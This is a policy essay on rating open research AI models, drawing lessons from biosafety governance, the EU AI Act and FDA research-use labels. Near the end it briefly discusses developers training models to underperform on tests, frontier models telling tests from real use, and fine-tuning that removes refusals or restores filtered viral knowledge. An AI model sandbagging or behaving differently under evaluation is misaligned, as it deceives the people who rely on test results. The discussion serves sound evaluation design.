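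The most direct evidence that public scores affect a small laboratory is a joking passage in the Olmo 3 report, written in the style of an overeager chatbot. The passage is about AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares chatbots' answers. Ettinger and colleagues write, "We're incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it", and explain that a smaller laboratory benefits greatly from the attention. AlpacaEval rewards appealing answers, so we can only guess whether harm grades would have the same effect.

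A group that wanted a better AILuminate grade could easily get one by making its model refuse more, but that would make the model less useful for research. It could also avoid being graded by publishing only base models. Ai2's Olmicro suite consists entirely of base models, but this isn't evidence that Ai2 was avoiding a grade, because it presents the suite as a successor to Pythia.

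## How have the life sciences governed open research that could be misused?

Biologists have dealt with a problem like Ai2's since the 1970s. Useful experiments can create something dangerous, and the field depends on sharing its results. Biologists and their governments have tried a voluntary pause, safety levels for laboratories, review committees, a request to cut the details from two papers and, since July 2026, a US ban on federal money for certain experiments. Most of these measures concern dual-use research, which is meant to do good but could also be used to cause harm.

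### Asilomar and the four levels

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a harmless bacterium given a gene from an animal virus could spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end.

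They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of the design of an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels:

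| Level | Type of experiment | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates a new type of organism that is unlikely to be more harmful | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Could well produce something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened host organisms |
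| High | Could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste |

Berg and colleagues asked researchers to put off experiments that were too dangerous for any laboratory of the time, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and working with toxin genes.

The weakened hosts were bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected them to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and the participants agreed to share improved versions freely with other researchers. But anyone relying on "disarmed" organisms first had to confirm by rigorous testing that they were disarmed.

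Berg and colleagues admitted that their risk estimates were partly guesswork. They called the levels interim and expected experiments to move up or down as evidence came in.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Today's biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, follow the same pattern. A class growing harmless bacteria works at BSL-1, and a team studying Ebola works at BSL-4. Accident reporting rules are also stricter at higher levels. According to a table of current and proposed rules from NIH (2026), a BSL-2 laboratory must immediately report a clear exposure to the material it handles, and a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory must also immediately report a possible exposure.

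In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes "red tape for low-risk research". The proposal was still under consideration in late November.

The Asilomar conference dealt with accidents. Its summary statement does not mention people who want to cause an outbreak, and containment does little to stop someone who reads a published method from repeating it elsewhere.

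### The Fink report

Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, and deliberate misuse became a much more urgent concern. A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink considered how to make misuse harder without damaging biology. The National Research Council published the committee's conclusions in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report.

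The committee thought it futile to restrict dangerous biology the way governments restrict nuclear material, because the knowledge and equipment had already spread around the world. Biomedical journals had published 491,620 articles in 2001 alone. The committee also doubted that anyone could define categories in advance that would separate legitimate research from prohibited research.

So the committee asked for review instead. It named seven "experiments of concern", which would:

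- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful
- make it spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

Under the plan, such experiments would need approval from the committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA research at some 400 US institutions, as the National Research Council explains in its summary. The Fink committee preferred improving communication between scientists and government over identifying and banning areas of research. It also expected rules that applied only to American researchers to have little effect, and called for an international forum to encourage similar measures elsewhere.

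The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a course on dual-use research, calls the report the most influential document on biosecurity since the attacks of 2001. One of the report's recommendations led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. But the government had no general policy for reviewing dual-use research until 2012, eight years after the report.

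### The bird-flu papers

In 2005, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus and supported their publication.

In 2011 two NIH-funded groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with a confirmed infection had died. The groups wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and what warning signs to look for in nature.

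In December 2011 NSABB advised publishing the papers' general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. It had never asked for such cuts before. It wanted the full results to go only to people who needed them, for example to monitor outbreaks. The journals *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back while governments looked for a way to arrange this limited access.

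Flu researchers then agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause in this type of work. The pause lasted until January 2013, as Yandell reported the following month in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's, subject to some further revision. The new versions explained the risks more clearly. Fouchier's paper, for example, now made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board concluded that the papers would not immediately help anyone to cause harm. It had also seen new evidence that the results could improve monitoring of bird flu, and it worried that secrecy would discourage countries from sharing information about outbreaks.

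Freedom-of-information law and export controls also made it hard to share the details with only some people, and nobody had found a workable way to do it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him an export licence.

The six votes against show that the experts still disagreed about Fouchier's paper. The case is stronger evidence for early review. When the board first saw the papers, the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his at a conference, so censoring the papers could have removed only part of the risk. An earlier review could have changed the experiments. Similarly, a developer that plans gated access to a model has to set up the application process before anyone else has the weights.

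### Reviewing research before it starts

On 29 March 2012, the day before NSABB announced its new advice, the US government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern". Federal agencies had to ask two things about each project in the life sciences. Does it involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes plague? And would it be reasonable to expect one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily? In symbols, if L is the list of agents and E the list of effects, a project needed review only if

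agent ∈ L and expected effect ∈ E.

A project that met both conditions could still go ahead, but the agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could include changing the experiment, adding containment or checking the results more often. If no plan was good enough, the agency could refuse to fund the project. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such research too.

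A list is easy to apply, but it misses anything not on it. The 15 agents included H5N1 but no coronavirus. In October 2014 the government separately paused funding for some work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 after adopting a further review process for potential pandemic pathogens.

The Covid-19 pandemic, and concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, led to a new policy in May 2024. It required special review for more studies but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but complained that the public would not learn enough about the research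 under review.

The policies differ in what they cover and in what happens to a project:

| Policy | Agents | Effects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 on a list | Seven | Review, with a plan to reduce risk |
| 2024, category 1 | A longer list | Nine | Review, mainly by the institution |
| 2024, category 2 | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic, or could after modification | Four | Additional review by the federal department |
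| 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven, if serious consequences for society are possible | No federal funding, or independent review in less clear cases |

### From review to a ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (roughly, work that makes a pathogen more dangerous) and requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Researchers quoted in *Science* called the order's wording vague and worried that it would stop studies with low risks and high potential benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

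The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Its list of seven effects is close to the Fink report's. The main additions are making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct agent. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

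The Fink committee wanted experiments on the list reviewed. The biggest change in the new policy is that it denies them federal money if they seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of the listed effects and could also seriously harm society. The policy covers all biological agents, which the government describes as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

Research that only "could potentially" have such an effect can still get money. The process has several steps:

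1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project might qualify and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution make a first comparison of risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they write a full assessment and a plan to prevent any prohibited result.
4. An independent federal body reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
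5. The institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of prohibited research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said their work was not covered.

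A study that makes tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug, to learn how resistance develops, did not need review under the 2012 policy because tuberculosis was not on the list. In 2026 the agent no longer matters and the effect is clearly covered, so the study's status depends on whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Experts could reasonably disagree about that, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to treatment. H5N1 experiments like those of 2011 are easier to classify. They would have needed review in 2012 and would almost certainly get no federal money today.

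The rules were not fully working by late 2026. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept all flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still told institutions to watch for that guidance and described the flagged projects as paused.

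### What biologists dislike about the rules

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but objects to the new definitions. It finds the difference between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous, even though that difference decides whether a project is denied funding or sent for review. The definitions do leave a lot to judgment. A project with a "substantial risk" of a listed effect falls under the ban, while one that "could potentially" have the effect goes to reviewers, and the policy gives no probability for either phrase.

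Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His doubts matter because he has spent years asking for stricter rules. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, saying she thought the policy was intended to discourage any infectious disease research.

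Vague wording does more harm when penalties are high. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that officials will later decide that a project broke the rules and impose the full five years without funding. The expected loss is only three months of funding (0.05 × 5 years), but few laboratories could survive the full penalty, so a cautious researcher might drop the project even if it is probably allowed.

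Some useful work has already stopped. The Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that about half of the 40 projects the US government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, and that others study antibodies with no direct link to a pathogen. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

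The government disputes that it is restricting ordinary science. The federal health department's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the policy as a single clear standard that is not intended to impede basic or applied research or its publication. The suspended tuberculosis projects make the government's denial hard to accept for now, though agencies could let many of them resume once the review system works.

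### Biological AI models

Some AI models work directly with the material that these rules cover. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, released Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. The model learned by predicting the next token in about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, much as OLMo learned from text. Scientists can use it to write new DNA sequences or to judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. The developers published the weights, code and training data, so Evo 2 is fully open.

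AILuminate can't grade it. Evo 2 reads and writes the letters A, C, G and T, so it can neither understand a question about weapons nor refuse to answer. A safety test has to measure what the model knows. One common measure is perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about each letter of a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(correct letter)),

where N is the number of letters and the sum covers all of them. A model that guesses equally among the four letters has a perplexity of 4. One that always gives the correct letter a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. Unusually high perplexity on a group of viruses suggests that the model has learned little about them.

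Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. They then tested the model and found that it did badly on those viruses. They were applying the same approach to DNA as the text filtering described earlier.

Later tests found that the protection was only partial. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had never seen, and slightly better than chance at recognizing medically important changes in a virus that was not in the extra data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge, and that even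 before this training the model contained some useful signals about the viruses despite the filtering.

Neither study shows that Evo 2 could help someone make a working virus. Predicting a sequence is much easier than designing one that functions, and a designer would also need a laboratory. Still, Berg and colleagues wanted researchers to test disarmed bacteria before relying on them. The Evo 2 team tested the filtered model, but the studies of how well the filter withstood retraining came after anyone could download the weights.

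US policy mostly does not restrict such models. Under the July 2026 policy, researchers may even design new biological agents if the work is purely computational and does not involve a foreign country or institution on a list of concerns. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

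The government also controls a later step, the purchase of made-to-order DNA. By 13 July 2027, researchers with NIH funding will have to buy it from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The screening works regardless of which model, if any, the buyer used, but the requirement doesn't cover buyers without federal funding.

### Restricting the data by level

Another proposal is to restrict the data that would make a biological model dangerous. At a February 2025 meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, more than 100 researchers supported controls on data to prevent the use of AI for purposes such as biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of these controls that sorts pathogen data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on biosafety levels, according to how much each type is expected to add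 to a model's dangerous abilities. A related proposal, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, followed in *Science* in February 2026.

Most biological data would stay open under these proposals. Restrictions would tighten at each level, and researchers might have to analyse the most sensitive data inside a secure computer system without downloading it. The proposals would apply mainly to new data, since nobody can take back what is already in public databases.

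NIH already controls access to some genetic data to protect the privacy of the people it came from, and in December 2025 it proposed stricter rules. But an attacker needs only one copy of the data, and restrictions could slow the research that finds and treats new diseases. NSABB had to weigh the same benefit of openness in 2012. Choosing which data to restrict also depends on experts predicting which data will matter to future models, and they could easily be wrong.

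### What AI ratings could borrow

US rules classify research by its possible effects. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to prevent a pandemic, but their aim did not exempt them from review. By the same reasoning, Ai2's statement that OLMo is for research should not in itself count for or against the model, though it is still evidence of who is likely to use the model and how.

Biosafety levels also have a different purpose from harm grades. A BSL-4 sign on a laboratory door means that the people inside are doing dangerous work with the strongest precautions available. It doesn't imply that the laboratory is bad at safety, whereas readers easily take a "Poor" grade as criticism of the developer. A level for AI models could instead specify the precautions a model needs, such as a filter before the public uses it.

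Assigning models levels for biological weapons risk would rank many of them differently than AILuminate does. OLMo would be near the lowest level and need few special precautions, while a much more capable open model would need a higher level even if it had excellent safety tuning.

Reviews would also happen earlier. Since the bird-flu dispute, US policy has placed the main review before the work begins, and reviewers can ask for changes. MLCommons graded OLMo five months after Ai2 had published the weights. A grade that late can still warn users, but it can't improve the original release. A review would fit more naturally before publication, or even before training, when a developer can still decide which data to leave out.

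Any such review should be light for most models. The Asilomar conference recommended little more than ordinary good practice for the lowest-risk experiments, and NIH now wants to cut the paperwork for low-risk work. If every small research model needed the same assessment as a frontier model, university groups would probably bear the largest burden relative to their budgets. The tuberculosis projects show how broadly worded rules can cover work that few people worry about.

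### Where the comparison fails

Containment works for pathogens because a laboratory can keep the physical samples in a freezer, count them and control who enters the room. But once model weights are public, people can copy them at almost no cost, so open weights are more like the published bird-flu papers than like the virus. Biologists never found a good way to restrict those papers.

The weakened bacteria of the 1970s also have no close equivalent among open models. They survived poorly outside the laboratory, and if one escaped, nobody would help it survive. With a filtered model, many people can try to restore what the developer removed, and they can keep trying until one of them succeeds.

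Employers and funders also oversee laboratories. The US government enforces its policy mainly by threatening to withdraw funding, and institutions have committees that check the work. This leaves gaps even in biology, because the ban does not cover private research, and institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to follow it. Ai2 receives some public funding, so a government could attach similar conditions to its models. But most of the volunteers who modify and repackage those models have no grant or committee overseeing their work.

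Reviewers in biology can usually say in advance what an experiment is for and which effects to look for, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. OLMo can help a student with an essay, write a phishing email or talk to someone in distress, and its users may connect it to new tools or train it for a different job. The Fink committee could describe its concerns in seven lines because they all involved disease, whereas AILuminate's twelve categories have much less in common.

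A model's hazard can also change as other models are released. OLMo's marginal risk for biological weapons fell as stronger open models appeared, whereas a virus is no safer when a more dangerous one appears in another laboratory, since either could escape. OLMo's self-harm risk doesn't fall in the same way, but the precautions that matter there depend on the app and its users, which a reviewer of the weights would not know.

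## How could a rating system handle these models?

A rating body that wants to treat research models differently first has to decide which models count as research models. Regulators have faced a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act exempts some research models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell diagnostic tests for research without the usual review.

### Research models under the EU AI Act

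The Act does not apply to AI models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate exclusion covers work on a model before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, use medical examples to show when the Act's research exemption applies. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only for research is exempt, but a hospital that builds a similar system and uses it in routine care is not. If a university buys a company's diagnostic tool and uses it only for research, the exemption doesn't apply, because the company built the tool for another purpose. They find the law unclear when developers start making a product and later turn it into a research project.

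They also point out that purposes change and are hard to prove, and that EU law has no single definition of scientific research. A company could present a product as research to avoid the rules. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, likewise reads the exclusion as narrow. People affected by the Act have asked for clearer guidance on it, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website.

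It is unclear whether the exclusion covers OLMo. Ai2 built the model for research and describes it that way, but its licence lets companies use it in products, which makes it harder to argue that research is its "sole purpose". A company that runs a customer-service chatbot on OLMo clearly can't use the exclusion. The Act could therefore apply to the model's weights in a commercial app but not to the same weights in a laboratory.

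The exclusion also has no limit on capability, so a frontier-scale model could in principle fall outside the Act if its developer built it and put it into service only for science. That would be hard to argue once anyone could download the model.

### General-purpose and open-source models

Many other language models count as "general-purpose AI models", and their providers have to document them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ operations. At six operations per parameter per token, as before, training the graded OLMo took an estimated 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ operations, just over the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so Ai2 could honestly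 report a figure above or below it.

The Commission changed this threshold after a public consultation. Its draft had included several smaller models as reference examples, but it then dropped them because non-commercial groups had trained them only for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Evo 2, the DNA model, doesn't meet the criterion however much computing it used, because it doesn't generate language.

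Uploading a model to a public site such as Hugging Face counts as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. But the Act's definition also requires a "commercial activity", and it isn't obvious that a nonprofit's research release is one.

Providers of open-source models get a partial exemption. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025, such as the graded OLMo, into compliance. The Commission has been able to fine providers of newer models since 2 August 2026.

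To qualify as open source, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. The European Commission gives "research-only use" as an example of a restriction that disqualifies a licence. Ai2 could strengthen its claim that OLMo is solely for science by adopting a research-only licence, but it would then lose the open-source exemption. Apache 2.0 preserves the exemption but weakens that claim. A developer may verify users' identities for safety and security without losing the exemption, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, but restricting access to researchers would probably go too far.

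### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For OLMo, a third is about 3.8 × 10²² operations, or training on another 900 billion tokens. The supervised fine-tuning of the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct used 3.4 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of that number.

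A volunteer who removes a model's refusals therefore almost never becomes its provider, even though the change could move the model from "Very Good" to "Poor". The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion. Anyone whose modification does meet it has to document only their own changes. A company that builds a chatbot on OLMo may still have separate duties as the provider of the whole AI system.

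The rules are stricter for models that may pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Providers of these models lose the open-source exemption and have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. But the Commission won't reclassify a model because it has good safeguards, so a provider can't avoid these duties by making its model refuse harmful requests.

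### Diagnostic tests "for research use only"

Suppose a company sells a kit that measures a protein in blood. Scientists want it for studying a disease, and hospitals might want it for diagnosing patients. The company can sell the kit without FDA review if it is for research and is labeled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

The research-use-only label alone doesn't make the kit exempt. FDA considers all the circumstances, including how the company markets the kit, when deciding whether the label is proper (*Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only*, 2013). Written or spoken statements that the kit may be used for diagnosis count against the company, according to G2 Intelligence, a publisher for the laboratory industry. RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that advertising alone may be enough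 to show that a company intends clinical use.

The agency's 2011 draft went further: a company could face enforcement if it knew, or had reason to know, that a laboratory was misusing its kit. Diagnostics firms objected, and the FDA removed that part, according to Citeline's *Knowledge Is Not Enough For Enforcement In FDA’s Final Research-Use Dx Guidance*. A company now mainly risks enforcement if it actively encourages clinical use. But according to Malone's *A New Chapter in FDA Regulation*, many clinical laboratories use research-only products in tests they develop themselves, a practice the FDA has long condemned. The label therefore restrains the companies that sell these products more than the laboratories that buy them.

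A rating body could apply the same approach to AI models by comparing the model card with the developer's advertising, prices and support contracts. The July 2024 OLMo would probably keep its research status, since Ai2 described it as a research artifact and warned about its output. Olmo 3 might lose that status because Ai2 has promoted the family for commercial applications, although it gives "research and educational use" as the purpose of one version.

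The FDA's approach differs from the "Common Use" clause described earlier, which depends on how many people adopt a use. It is fairer to developers, who can't control what strangers do with downloaded weights, but the clause would protect the public better, because a model with a million users can harm them whether or not its developer advertised it.

### Four designs and five cases

A rating body could give every model the same kind of grade, leave research models ungraded, or grade them and add a notice. It could also replace the single grade with two ratings, one for the dangerous capability of the weights and one for the responses of each deployed system.

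The table applies these designs to five cases, using some invented numbers. The reference system violates the rules in 2% of its responses, and OLMo on its own does so in 40%. A company builds a chatbot on OLMo with a filter that stops 95% of the violations, which lowers the rate to 2% and earns the chatbot a "Good". The frontier-scale model, which its developer calls a research model, refuses almost every harmful request, but someone who removed its refusals could get serious help with hacking or biology.

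| Model | Same grade for all | No grade for research | Grade with a notice | Two ratings (weights; responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | Poor, but hard to interpret | None | Poor, with notice | Low; none until deployed |
| OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct | Poor | None | Poor, with notice | Low; Poor if deployed bare |
| Commercial chatbot built on OLMo | Good | Good | Good | Low; Good |
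| Biological model such as Evo 2 | No grade possible | None | Notice only | Needs specialist tests; none |
| Frontier-scale open-weight "research" model | Very Good | None | Very Good, with notice | High; Very Good |

"Low" assumes a small, old base model, like the one behind OLMo. For OLMo itself, it is an expectation based on size and age, and a tester would have to confirm it.

All four designs rate the chatbot "Good", so the choice between them matters little to people who use only finished, rated products. It matters much more for the frontier-scale model, because only the two-rating design shows that its weights are dangerous.

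### The same grade for every model

If a rating system uses only one kind of grade, a consumer who installs OLMo at home gets a clear warning, and a company learns that the model needs a filter or more training before customers see it. MLCommons advises users to go by the grade for the configuration they use, which for the company is the finished chatbot. A scientist learns little, because Ai2's model card already says the model has no safety training. Someone who doesn't know this might reject OLMo as badly made when it would have been a good control for an experiment.

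The frontier-scale model is the worst case for this design. It gets a much better grade than OLMo if it has good safety tuning, and the same "Poor" if it has none, even though it could do far more damage. Neither grade shows the difference in capability. MLCommons partly addresses this problem by warning that its test has only "negative predictive power", meaning that it can find weaknesses but can't show that a model is safe.

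Each model is fairly cheap to test. If producing and judging a response costs a tenth of a cent, a price assumed here for illustration, 12,000 prompts cost $12. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, so testing all of them would have cost about $2.4 million. New models would also need testing every day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that models differ in architecture, which makes it harder to run one test on all of them. A rating body would probably have to test only the most popular models, which would leave out most research models because few of them are popular.

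This design's main advantage is that a developer gains nothing by labeling a product as research. A developer could still make its model refuse too many requests, or submit a filtered system for grading and then publish the weights without the filter as if they had the same grade.

### No grade for research models

Leaving research models out of the ratings avoids an unfair comparison, but it also removes a useful warning for companies and consumers, who might see no grade beside OLMo and assume that it is about as safe as other free models. Scientists would lose little, since developers such as Ai2 publish their own safety scores. The rating body would lose a way to check its own test, because MLCommons used OLMo's bad result to see whether the test could detect an untuned model.

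The rating body would do less testing, but it would need people to decide which models count as research and to hear complaints from developers it turned down. This work could easily cost more than $12 a model.

This design also creates the strongest incentive to cheat, because a company that expects a "Poor" can avoid it by writing "research" in the documentation. If only products existed, companies with good grades would publish them, and buyers could soon protect themselves by assuming the worst about any model without a grade.

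Genuine research models make a missing grade much harder to interpret. Suppose 10 honest research releases and 4 bad products all have no grade. A buyer who distrusts all 14 is unfair to the 10 research groups, while one who trusts the research label may choose a bad product. The companies behind the bad products would benefit from the research groups' reputation.

The frontier-scale model would also go ungraded, even though it is the one outsiders most need information about. A size limit could fix that, but the rating body would then have to measure capability anyway.

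### The same grade with a notice

A rating system could keep the bad grade as a warning and add a notice that explains it. The notice on OLMo's row might read, "Published for research. No safety training. Tested without a filter." A consumer would learn to avoid the bare model, and a company would see that the grade has a known cause, which the company can probably fix. A scientist looking for an untuned control could search for the notice.

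Adding the notice takes little more work than grading the model, since someone only has to read the developer's documentation and check it. The notice would have prevented most of the confusion over OLMo in December 2024, when its row looked like all the others.

A similar proposal already exists in China. Tse and colleagues cite a safety framework in which the country's cybersecurity standards committee asks developers and open-source communities to tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. The request covers all open models, not just research models, and concerns what developers tell users rather than what a rating body publishes.

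People can ignore a notice, as the clinical laboratories do with research-only kits. The notice may also disappear when someone copies the model to another page. A notice on the rating body's website would remain, but someone who found the copy would have to go to that website to see it.

A company could misuse the notice to excuse a bad grade by implying that nobody should expect good behaviour from a research model. It would gain less than from a full exemption because the "Poor" would still be visible. The notice would be much harder to abuse if it gave only facts that outsiders can check, and these would still be enough to explain OLMo's grade. Outsiders can check "no safety training" if the training data is public, but "for research" is a claim about intentions.

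On the frontier-scale model, though, the notice could do harm. "Very Good" suggests that the model is safe, and "for research" suggests that serious people are in charge of it. A reader wouldn't learn from either phrase what the model could do once someone had removed its refusals.

### One rating for weights and another for systems

For the capability rating, testers would remove any refusals, train the model further on the dangerous subject and measure how much it could help an attacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The response rating would work much like an AILuminate grade but apply only to a system that somebody offers to users. If an operator put OLMo online without a filter, the "Poor" would go to the operator rather than to Ai2.

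Tse and colleagues argue, with good reason, that testers should judge open weights by what a well-resourced group could get them to do, and closed models by how the provider runs them, including its monitoring and refusals. A rating based on what the average downloader can do would underestimate the danger of open weights, because experts can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to use.

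The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the European Union, separates the measurements in a similar way. Its *Best Practice* advises evaluators to decide why they are running a test before they choose it, and to measure the different parts of a concept separately. It deals mainly with capability tests and leaves tests of safeguards, and of how models tend to behave, to other documents. This is advice for testers, not a plan for public ratings, but a single "safety" grade would fit it badly.

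With two ratings, a consumer would need only the one for the app. A company would check both, because a low capability rating for the weights doesn't show how its chatbot will treat a customer in distress. A scientist would learn whether the weights need special precautions, and a research group would not get a bad mark just for leaving out safety tuning. This is also the only design that could produce a useful rating for Evo 2, although testers would need biological tests instead of questions in English.

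The capability rating would be expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that tests involving fine-tuning need a lot of computing power, which makes them hard to run on thousands of models. A cheap first test would reduce the number of models that need the full one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full worst-case test costs $100,000 and a simple test of dangerous knowledge costs $100. Running the full test on 1,000 models would cost $100 million. Giving all of them the simple test first, and the full test only to the 10 that look worrying, would cost $1.1 million.

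*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that an evaluation has to be informative enough for its purpose, and that if two are equally effective, the regulator should prefer the less burdensome one. A simple knowledge test would probably be enough to show that OLMo is far below any danger level, but it couldn't rule out that further training would make the frontier-scale model more dangerous. The paper also recommends that researchers record how effective and how burdensome their tests are, since regulators can't compare them otherwise.

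Most derivatives would not need a capability rating of their own. If testers have already tried to make the original model as dangerous as they could, their result should cover any version made with less effort. A version with much more training would need a new test. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, the methods, the model's tools or the way it is released.

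Neither rating depends on the developer's purpose, so a developer could not improve a rating by labelling a product as research. A developer could instead train a model to do badly on the tests. This would work best against testers who only asked the model questions, because testers who trained it further might bring out the hidden ability. Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models can increasingly tell tests from real use. An operator could submit a chatbot with an excellent filter and weaken the filter later, so the rating body would have to check the live product from time to time.

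A public capability rating would also help attackers choose which model to download. The rating body could publish only a broad level and keep the details private, but a rating of "High" would still be a hint. Testing would be safer before the weights are public, when the developer can still withhold them.

With two ratings, OLMo's low capability rating might also reassure an app developer who never submits the finished chatbot for testing. A person in distress would then face the same risk as before, but the developer would see no "Poor" rating as a warning. Also publishing a clearly labeled response rating for the bare model would reduce that problem but bring back some of the original confusion.

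### What researchers and rating bodies have proposed

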